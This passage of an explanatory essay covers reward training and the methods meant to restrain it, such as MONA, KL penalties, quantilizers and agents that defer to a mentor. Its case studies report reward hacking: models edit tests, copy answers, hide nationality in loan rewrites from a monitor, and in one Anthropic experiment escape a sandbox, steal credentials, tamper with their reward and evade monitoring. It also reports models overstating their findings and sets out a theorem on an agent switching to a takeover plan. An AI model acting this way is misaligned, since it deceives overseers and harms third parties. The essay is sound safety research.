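| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
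| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On 30 problems from the AIME competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The reward-trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also gave a high probability to the solutions that the reward-trained model wrote. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one with sound reasoning for most of them. They concluded that reward had made the model more reliable at what it could already do, much as sharpened sampling does, but had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

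They attribute this to the enormous number of possible texts. A program can start with random moves in Go and still win some games, but random text almost never solves a mathematics problem. Reward training therefore has to start from a model that has learned to imitate human writing, and it mostly reinforces solutions the model already tends to produce. Training on the written reasoning of a stronger AI did let a model solve new problems, so in these experiments imitating a better demonstrator added more new ability than reward did.

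The evidence is limited because the models were small by current standards and the training lasted only a few hundred steps. Some of the other algorithms Yue and colleagues tested kept the score with 256 attempts the same or raised it slightly, and one reward-trained model solved a programming problem that its starting model had not. The researchers left open whether much more training would change the result. They also suggested that agents might learn more if they could act repeatedly and see the consequences, as Silver and Sutton propose.

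*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers the title of the earlier paper, and argues that reward can take a model beyond its base model if training follows a curriculum. A curriculum could help because training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds one. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training allows eight attempts, there is less than a 0.1% chance that any of them earns a reward. But if easier problems first teach the model a step that the hard one needs, and its success rate rises to one in 100, the chance of a reward is almost 8%.

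The two sides also disagree about what counts as a new ability. If a base model gets each step of a twenty-step proof right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If reward training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will complete the proof 36% of the time. A test of single steps would show only that the model had become more reliable at steps it could already do, but in practice only the trained model can write the proof.

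### Proofs and experiments in autumn 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

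These systems were first trained to imitate human text, so that starting point does not limit a system to human level once developers add other kinds of training. We cannot tell from the proofs how much of the ability came from reward, because the companies also use AI-written training data, teams of agents and very large numbers of attempts. Nobody has published what the underlying base models could do with the same resources.

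Results in AI research are more mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best result achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and the other model in the test achieved 2%. The models' reports also overstated their findings.

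One likely reason for the contrast is the quality of the check. A proof checker is fast and almost never accepts a false proof, while a training experiment is slow and expensive, and its result depends partly on luck. The task also matters. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed training methods to reduce common faults in models, such as deception and flattery, and that the best of these methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents had benchmarks to aim at, and Anthropic was assessing its own models, but the result makes it hard to argue that reward-trained systems cannot do original research at all.

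### When the score and the intention differ

Reward can reinforce a strategy that nobody thought of, even if the developer would have disapproved of it. Rogero's survey covers many recent cases of reward hacking. The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted it in about 80% of runs on an early version of one set of programming tasks. In June 2026, the software company Cursor used an AI to examine a newer Claude model's work on another programming test. The examining AI judged that 63% of the successful solutions were copied from a known answer rather than worked out.

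Instructing models not to hack the reward does not reliably stop them. In one of METR's experiments from 2025, a model hacked the reward in 80% of runs. The rate was the same when it was asked not to cheat, and 95% when it was asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. Findings differ on whether more capable models hack the reward more often, but the models' methods have clearly become more elaborate. Kunvar Thaman, who built another of the tests in the survey, found that models openly justified the hack in their written reasoning in 72% of cases.

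A reward model that imitates human taste can also have odd effects. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced this to a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The company then trained new models on some of those answers, and they learned the habit by imitation.

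Imitators can learn shortcuts too. Rogero mentions a network that learned to detect pneumonia from labelled X-rays, partly by recognising which hospital had taken them, and did badly on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals. But its training never rewarded it for changing how it was scored, because the labels stayed the same whatever it did. An agent that acts during training can learn that it gets more reward by changing the test than by doing the task.

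OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that forms an idea of its grader and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. Such a model may seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research taught OpenAI's model o3 about cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with people's instructions. As its reward training progressed, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences. METR found in August 2026 that the agents involved in a real security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

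In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour. They deliberately left out the usual precautions and trained a large Claude model with reward on 80 of the company's real training tasks that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation it did this after confirming that the target appeared to be real. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader seemed to want it, and tried to get around safety monitoring.

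Before this training, the same model had never carried out an unauthorised attack in these tests. Reward was the likely cause of the attacks, whereas Anthropic traced the bad behaviour in the blackmail experiments mainly to stories the model had imitated. Qi and colleagues found no sign that their model tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, and it behaved well when there was no clear grader, so ordinary safety tests barely revealed the problem. The attacks were simulated, and the researchers had chosen tasks that invite cheating. The study therefore shows that this behaviour can emerge when precautions fail, but not that it emerges in every training run.

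Rogero also summarises an earlier Anthropic study, from November 2025, in which learning to hack rewards made a model more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human judgements removed this behaviour from casual conversations, where people could easily see it, but not from more complex tasks.

Developers have several partial remedies. Making tests harder to cheat on helps, but a more capable model may find a new way to cheat. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal cheating, but penalising the model for what the monitor finds may teach it to cheat without writing about it. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable, so that doing so does not teach it to break rules. Rogero reports that this has worked better than other methods at preventing cheating from leading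 to other misbehaviour, though it has gaps and nobody fully understands why it works.

### Approving each step

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to keep some of the benefit of reward without rewarding plans that people do not understand. They call it *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the total of all later rewards. With MONA, training adjusts each action only according to

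the immediate reward + an overseer's approval of that action.

The overseer, who may be a person or a model of human judgement, rates the action by whether it seems likely to help later, without waiting to see whether it does. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans if each step looks sensible to the overseer when the agent takes it. But an early step that helps only by making a later cheat possible gets no extra reward, even if the overseer would not recognise the cheat, because the later reward does not count towards that step.

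The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. An AI judge rewarded the tests for being correct but did not check whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, and then a program just good enough to pass them. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on a hidden set of proper tests.

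In the second setting, the model decided on loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described the same finances more sceptically for a teacher from England than for one from Wales, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality detected nothing. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid the information. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

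The third was a simple grid in which an agent pushed blocks into a hole for one point each, minus 0.01 points for every move. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first block. If the agent looked far enough ahead, it learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole. An honest game of five moves would earn 0.95 points, and a cheating game of fifteen moves would earn 1.85. With MONA, the agent pushed in a single block and stopped, though it needed reasonably accurate approval to do the task consistently.

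The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing it on the decisions of a second, unchanging model that read the rewritten application. The first model soon learned to influence that model through its tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned. This conflicts directly with Silver and Sutton, who want rewards to come from consequences because a judge who cannot see them will miss good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues leave the consequences out because the same limitation keeps the judge from rewarding harmful strategies that the judge does not understand.

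An agent trained with MONA would therefore miss surprising successes. It would probably never play Move 37, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. It could still do better than an imitator, since people can recognise a good step that they would not have thought of. How much better depends on the overseer. The strictest overseer approves only steps that would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone, while a looser one also approves steps that would help a more capable agent. An overseer could also use a prediction market or consult a team of experts. But traders in the market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without reporting the cheating.

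MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent still has an incentive to make each action look better to the overseer than it is. A model that has learned elsewhere to cheat over many steps, for instance by copying a character, may also continue, because MONA only avoids rewarding such cheating.

The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they are weak evidence about tasks with thousands. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect reward hacking and correct it before it caused catastrophic harm. MONA might be worth using against attacks like those in Anthropic's simulations, since an overseer who assessed each action separately could have refused to approve the theft of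 a password, whatever it led to. The steps must be small enough that no single one can do serious damage, and Farquhar and colleagues do not know how small that is for an agent with strongly superhuman abilities.

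## Keeping a reward-trained agent close to human behaviour

MONA limits harm by changing what an agent is rewarded for. A developer can also leave the reward alone and penalise the agent for acting unlike a person. To do this, the developer trains a copy of an imitator to maximise the reward minus a penalty that grows as the copy's policy moves away from the original's. The reward should lead the copy to learn abilities that the demonstrators lacked, while the penalty should keep it from doing things they would almost never do.

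### Putting a price on distance

Researchers call the fixed imitator the *base policy*. Let π₀ be the base policy, π the agent's policy and r(a) the reward for an output a. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe several common training methods as attempts to maximise

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β is the price of each unit of distance. The best policy has a simple form:

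π(a) = π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each output keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Bayes' rule has the same form, which explains the title of the forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. The base policy corresponds to a belief held before the evidence, and the reward corresponds to the evidence.

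Suppose the engineer's copy can respond to a software fault in three ways, and the reward is the share of tests that pass afterwards.

| Action | Reward | Imitator | Agent, β = 0.1 | Agent, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty repair | 0.5 | 60% | 6.8% | almost 0 |
| Careful repair | 0.8 | 39.9% | 91.5% | 1.8% |
| Editing the tests | 1.0 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 98.2% |

With the higher penalty for diverging from the imitator, the agent makes careful repairs more than twice as often as the imitator and rarely cheats. With the lower penalty, it cheats nearly every time. The first agent is 0.66 nats from the imitator and the second is 6.7. The developer can't tell from the formula alone where between these two penalties frequent cheating begins, because that depends on how rarely the imitator cheats and how much excess reward cheating receives. A developer who knew the size of that excess could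 correct the reward instead.

A commenter on the same post called staying close to the original text distribution "more of a hack" than working out what one wants and rewarding that. Rewarding what one wants would be better if developers could do it reliably, but the record of reward hacking suggests that they often can't.

The penalty does use the safer direction of KL divergence, in which a single deleted database made the distance infinite. An agent with a finite penalty therefore never does anything that the base policy gives a probability of exactly zero. But a language model gives every token some probability, however small, so in practice the penalty discourages strange behaviour without ruling it out.

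### Average distance and the worst case

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a different kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a system tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's *quantilizer* instead ranks the actions of a base policy, here the imitator, by reward and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 0.01, it acts as the imitator does in the best 1% of its attempts. With q = 1 it is the imitator, and as q approaches zero it always takes the highest-reward action that the imitator might take.

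A quantilizer divides the base probability of each action in the chosen fraction by q and gives every other action a probability of zero, except that an action on the boundary falls somewhere in between. No event can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the imitator. If the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something terrible, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

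The same limit applies to harm the developer forgot to mention. If the imitator causes an average of $50 of hidden damage a day, the quantilizer causes at most $5,000, whatever the damage is and however badly the developer wrote the reward. *Explained Simply*, a forum post, adds that only a quantilizer achieves the most reward under a limit of this kind for every possible true goal.

A common method called *best-of-n sampling* has a similar limit. The program draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. An output that appears once in a million samples has at most about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being among 100 samples, so it has no greater chance of being chosen. Beirami and colleagues prove that the distance from the base policy is at most

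ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 3.6 nats for n = 100. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. It can be far too high when the base policy has few possible outputs. With two equally likely answers, for example, the true distance never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples the program draws.

An agent could spend the same 3.6 nats very differently. Suppose it takes the one-in-a-million action with probability 0.3 and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its distance is

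0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.000001) + 0.7 × ln(0.7) ≈ 3.8 − 0.25 ≈ 3.5 nats.

The action has become 300,000 times as likely, but the KL penalty includes only the logarithm of this number, 12.6, weighted by the 30% probability that the agent takes the action. Best-of-100 has a similar KL divergence, 3.6 nats, but it makes many good outputs somewhat more likely, while nearly all of the agent's divergence comes from one output. The two policies score about the same because KL divergence is an average. A quantilizer instead limits how much more likely any single action can become.

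The agent would concentrate its budget like this only if the reward made it worthwhile. Under the formula for the best policy, the terrible action would need about 13β more reward than everything else to reach a probability of 0.3. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and β is 0.22, no action can become more than about 94 times as likely, which is close to the quantilizer's limit. If β is 0.05, the limit is about 485 million times. A large β and a bounded reward together give some protection against the worst case, but this weakens if rewards add up over a long task.

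Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied rewards without such bounds. They treat the reward as the true value of an output plus an error, and ask how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose one output in a million has an error of a million points. An agent that produces this output 1% of the time gains 10,000 points on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, a one-in-a-million error is less than five standard deviations, so producing it 1% of the time gains almost nothing.

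In the first case, which statisticians call *heavy-tailed*, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. With light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed, but they warn that future rewards may not be, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

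As with online imitation, a limit on every event also restricts good ones. The chance of a brilliant design can rise from one in a million to at most one in ten thousand, while a KL budget could allow the design 30% of the time, just as it could allow the disaster. The quantilizer accepts this restriction because its reward is not a reliable way to tell brilliant designs from disasters.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. One task rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, when the aim was to travel without falling. Another rewarded a car for being far to the right, when the aim was to climb a hill to a finish line. The third was a pinball game in which players can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Agents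 trained on reward alone exploited all three rewards; the robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over.

The quantilizers outperformed these agents on every task, but they did not always beat plain imitation. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer controlled the robot much better than the imitator did. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the theoretical guarantee. This may be due to a lack of data. The pinball record had 380 games, so a system that learns only from the best tenth has just 38. Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the reward can *underrate* an action. If it can badly underrate actions but not badly overrate them, either imitation or pure reward-seeking has the better guarantee.

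Quantilizing each decision separately is also much less safe than quantilizing a whole plan. Suppose a disaster requires a particular trade on each of ten successive days, and the system uses q = 0.1 each day. Each trade can become ten times as likely, so the disaster can become ten billion times as likely. Choosing from the best tenth of ten-day plans would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but the system would have to generate and judge the plans in advance.

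### A tournament of Diplomacy

In 2022, Meta used a KL penalty to build agents that played no-press Diplomacy better than most people while keeping much of the human style of play. In this strategy game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move at the same time and cannot talk, but they need one another's support, which they signal through their moves.

This makes it a poor game for learning without human data. An earlier Meta agent called DORA, which started from random play and learned by playing against itself, was superhuman in a two-player version but did badly in the full game. It had developed conventions that human players did not share.

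Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an imitator on human games and used it to restrain a planner. On each turn, the planner looked for moves with a high value of

expected reward − λ × KL(planned policy ‖ human imitator).

The agent, Diplodocus, modelled players as differing in λ, with some keeping close to human habits and others playing more for the best result. It predicted fairly human play from the others, then used a very small λ for itself to choose stronger moves in response.

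Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. A player facing equal opponents would score about 14% on average. The table ranks the 43 participants who played at least five games, using a rating that adjusts for starting positions and the strength of opponents.

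| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-rated human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot, trained to beat human imitators | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The margins are one standard error, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim it was. Diplodocus clearly played at the level of the experts in this group. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

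Without the penalty, an agent called DNVI drifted away from human play as it trained, even though it began as a copy of human players. It scored 15% against a mixed group of AI agents, compared with 28% for Diplodocus-High. Diplodocus-High, which trained with the penalty, became much stronger while continuing to predict human moves well.

The result shows that a reward-trained agent can outperform most of its demonstrators while keeping their style. It is weaker evidence about safety, because in Diplomacy the reward and the penalty mostly favour the same things. An agent that ignores human conventions loses allies and then the game. But when a programming agent can get more reward by editing the tests, the reward encourages it to depart from human behaviour, and only the penalty discourages it.

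### Close to the copy, far from the person

These limits can only be as good as the base policy. Suppose the engineer would never delete the customer database, but the engineer's copy does so by mistake once in a thousand decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may then delete it once in ten. Cohen and colleagues study this problem for KL penalties in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

They prove in Proposition 1 that an agent can be infinitely far from a person even when the agent is as close as you like to a copy and the copy is as close as you like to the person. The proof needs only two actions, such as deleting the database and leaving it alone. The engineer's copy is very close to the engineer in the direction that imitation training measures. An agent that behaves exactly like the copy is at distance zero from it, but infinitely far from the engineer. Rewarding the agent for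 deleting the database makes this worse, because the agent can then delete it half the time at a distance of 2.8 nats from the copy.

One might hope to solve this with a better copy. Theorem 1 concerns a very good one, the idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computer program as a possible explanation. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length. The theorem says that after a simple event that has never happened before, an agent can get almost the highest possible reward while staying fairly close to this predictor. The proof builds a rival for every explanation:

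1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators' actions.
2. Write a second program that does the same until a certain *unprecedented event*, such as the company's millionth customer signing up. From then on, it searches for a plan with nearly the highest reward and follows it.
3. The second program is longer only by the instructions for recognising the event, calculating the reward, running the search and deciding when a plan is good enough. If this takes D extra bits, its starting weight is at least 2⁻ᴰ times that of the original.
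4. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions. No amount of data from before the event can change their relative weights.
5. When the event happens, programs that now expect reward-seeking have at least about 2⁻ᴰ of the total weight. An agent that follows the plan is therefore at most D bits from the predictor over the rest of its life.

The switch adds to the agent's KL divergence only once. If D is 10,000 bits, or slightly more than a kilobyte of code, the switch adds at most about 6,900 nats, whether the plan lasts for an hour or a century. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token could accumulate that much allowance in about 690,000 tokens by imitating people perfectly until the event. A penalty of β per nat would not prevent the switch either if the plan kept earning enough reward for long enough.

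Cohen and colleagues worry about this because an advanced agent might get the most reward by taking control of how people calculate its reward and stopping them from interfering. A program that adds up rewards is very short, so aiming for this outcome does not make D large. The theorem holds even if the demonstrators would never behave this way, so their good character gives no protection.

More data from the demonstrators helps, but extremely slowly. It uses up the simple events, so D has to include a longer description of the next one. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, an agent's billionth step is an event with a short description. So is its trillionth, and there are always later numbers with short names. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still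 meet new road conditions after training on enormous datasets. However, a simple event may be so far in the future that a particular agent never reaches it.

The theorem shows that a certain budget is enough for the dangerous plan, so a lifetime budget well below that might still prevent it. It doesn't show that ordinary training would find the plan. Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a developer limits *total variation distance*, which measures how much probability the agent moves from some actions to others, only the actions with the highest possible reward become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the person. An agent allowed to move 1% of its probability might put it all on an action the person would never take.

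### The teacher who said nothing

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base policy was Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model. The same model, unmodified, wrote the student's lines. The teacher's reward was another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Being kind or giving good advice would have been a sensible way to earn a high rating.

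The researchers first tried a fixed penalty on each token for departing from human behaviour, as developers usually did. Once the agent found a strategy with high reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore designed a network that could not exceed a fixed limit on its total departure from human behaviour in each 256-token conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

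The agents learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher usually led to an empty reply, which the rating model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent could stay silent for the whole conversation, and it also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it was silent less consistently. In both cases, most of the divergence from the base model came from the first few empty lines. After that, the base model also assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing to say nothing added almost no divergence.

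Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared the teachers and rated the base model above the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and above the 20-nat agent in 89%. Reward training made the teacher worse, even with a fairly small budget.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can do every time what the base model does in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher kept answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the training text. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people the model had copied, much as Proposition 1 allows.

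Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total distance allowed, which halved the average distance per token. Empty lines were about as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20, so the agent looked no more human despite the lower average. Average distance per token can therefore be a misleading measure of safety, and they recommend that developers watch the total.

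The experiment supports the theory's claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there while incurring only a small penalty. The theory's other claim, about simple plans for getting the most reward, may also be right, but the experiment doesn't test it. Silence is a simple pattern regardless of how much reward it earns, and the agent was far too weak to plan a takeover.

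### Anchoring to an imitator that asks

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with the online imitator that queries the demonstrator when its candidate models disagree. As long as the true model stays among the candidates, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no policy within a finite number of nats of the imitator can take it.

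The agent may also ask for help instead of acting, and must do so if the candidates have no action in common. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as going from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The new rule blocks the plan in Theorem 1 as long as the demonstrator would certainly not carry it out. It gives much less protection against actions people very rarely take. If the demonstrator has a one-in-a-million chance of taking a terrible action, a limit of 3.6 nats still allows the agent to take it with a probability of about 0.3, because the limit applies to an average even when the distance is measured from the person. To protect against both, a developer would also have to limit how much the probability of any single action can increase, for instance by quantilizing.

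The method also has the practical drawbacks of online imitation, since a person has to stay available and nobody can yet run the imitator on a task as complex as writing text. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a group of networks as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every important possibility. They expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

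In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, a reader objected that the plan stops working as soon as someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. The reader also argued that people can judge results in more situations than they can act in. For example, someone might reward an AI for curing malaria even if the cure involved steps that no person would have taken. Another participant doubted that imitation is fundamentally more limited, since a person who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably also say what normal behaviour would be there. Both agreed that there are limits but differed, mainly on how much an AI can achieve by abnormal means before those means become dangerous.

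### Ideal predictors and real networks

No real system can run the predictor in Theorem 1. Cohen and colleagues regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that its failure should make people wary of systems that come closer to it. The failure depends on the predictor's uncertainty in new situations. It has too little evidence to rule out strange behaviour, so it gives such behaviour some probability, and the agent uses that probability.

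Some neural imitators have the opposite fault and are most certain in situations least like their training data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied networks that learned to control simulated robots from demonstrations. For each situation, a network predicted the demonstrator's average action and how much the action would vary. The predicted variation shrank to almost nothing in situations far from the demonstrations, where it should have grown.

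A KL penalty based on such a network can become very large. If the agent's average action differs from the imitator's by one unit, the difference adds about 50 nats when the imitator's predicted standard deviation is 0.1, and about 5,000 when it is 0.01. The agent then has to follow a confident but poor prediction in the situations where it needs to learn something new, which makes training slow and unstable.

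Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a different kind of imitator, whose uncertainty increases away from the demonstrations. Their agents then learned much better, including on difficult tasks with a simulated hand. But the agent in Theorem 1 exploits this same uncertainty. It leaves room for the agent to improve on the demonstrators, but also to do things they would never have allowed. An overconfident imitator restrains the agent more tightly, but holds it to predictions that may be bad.

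Unlike these robot controllers, language models give a separate probability to every token, and the Mixtral experiment suggests that their predictions are uncertain enough for an agent to exploit. A participant in the forum discussion compared the result to the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. Here, the search was carried out by reward training, and the KL budget limited how far from the base model it could go.

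Not all developers use the penalty. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all the most advanced language models of the time were reward-trained agents with a KL penalty for diverging from a predictive base model. DeepSeek included such a penalty in GRPO, a training method it introduced that year, and kept it when training its R1 reasoning model. In 2025, ByteDance left the penalty out of its openly published method, DAPO, because a model that learns to reason at length has to diverge far from its initial model. The companies behind the leading models of 2026 do not publish their full training objectives, so outsiders cannot assume that these models were trained with any such penalty.

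Many methods also limit how far the policy can move in a single update. *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base*, a forum post that traces the history of these limits, suggests that they may be one reason language models seem less prone to bizarre solutions than the game-playing agents of the 2010s. But thousands of small updates in the same direction can still take a policy very far from the imitator. Even a penalty tied to the original model may affect style more than aims. One reply to the post argued that such a penalty mostly works at the level of sentences, so a model can still write paragraphs of natural English whose "natural conclusion" is that it should cheat.

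## Reward-seeking agents that defer to a mentor

A KL penalty or a quantilizer ties everything an agent does to an imitator. Other designs let the agent seek reward in familiar circumstances but have it defer to a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy, where other agents would experiment. A demonstrator limits how well an imitator can perform, whereas a mentor sets a minimum for the agent's performance, because the agent can always fall back on the mentor's methods and needs good evidence before it replaces them.

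### The danger of trying everything

Reinforcement learning agents usually have to explore, taking actions to find out what they do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, illustrates the danger with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that knows nothing about them can only guess. Most theoretical work avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. That assumption fails if, for example, an agent erases the only copy of a customer database.

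*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that, in any environment a computer could simulate, eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they are then in. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, since any untried series of actions might lead to something better. The paper proves that, as a result, every event either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that no course of action brings nearly perfect reward forever, and it does not show how soon this happens.

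Cohen and colleagues therefore designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, its rate of deferring falls toward zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, it outperformed the mentor. However, deferring makes only exploration safe. When Mentee acts for itself, it follows its best guess, and a wrong guess in a new situation could still destroy it.

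### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to make the agent's own decisions safe as well. Their agent has a set of *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow from its actions. It updates their weights by Bayes' rule, as the online imitator does with its candidate policies. At each step it then does the following:

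1. Keep the most probable world-models, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β.
2. Find each plan's lowest expected reward under any of these models. This is the plan's pessimistic value.
3. Choose the plan with the highest pessimistic value.
4. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculate what the mentor would earn. If this beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, let the mentor act. Also let the mentor act if the pessimistic value is zero.

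Expected rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and early rewards count more than late ones. Suppose the engineer's company uses such an agent to speed up the customer database. The agent can make routine adjustments, or it can rewrite the storage format while customers are using the system, which nobody at the company has done.

| World-model | Weight | Routine adjustments | Live rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
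| A: rewriting is harmless | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| B: rewriting corrupts the data | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Weighted average | | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Worst case | | 0.60 | 0.05 |

An agent that maximises average reward chooses the rewrite. So does a pessimistic agent with β = 0.8, because model A has enough weight on its own, so the agent ignores model B. With β = 0.95, the agent must keep both models, and it makes routine adjustments. If it estimates that the engineer would earn 0.80, and the random margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, it defers with probability 10%.

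The engineer's decisions also make the agent less timid. Every time the engineer makes a routine adjustment and nothing breaks, the agent gives less weight to models that predicted a disaster. Model B loses no weight, because both models predict the same results until somebody tries a live rewrite.

### What is certain about the pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the world-models, that the mentor's true policy is among the mentor-models, and that actual rewards always stay above some fixed positive amount. They then prove two results about performance, both of which hold with probability 1:

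- The agent's value approaches at least the mentor's. More exactly, the lower limit of (agent's value − mentor's value) over time is at least zero (Corollary 6).
- The probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero (Corollary 7).

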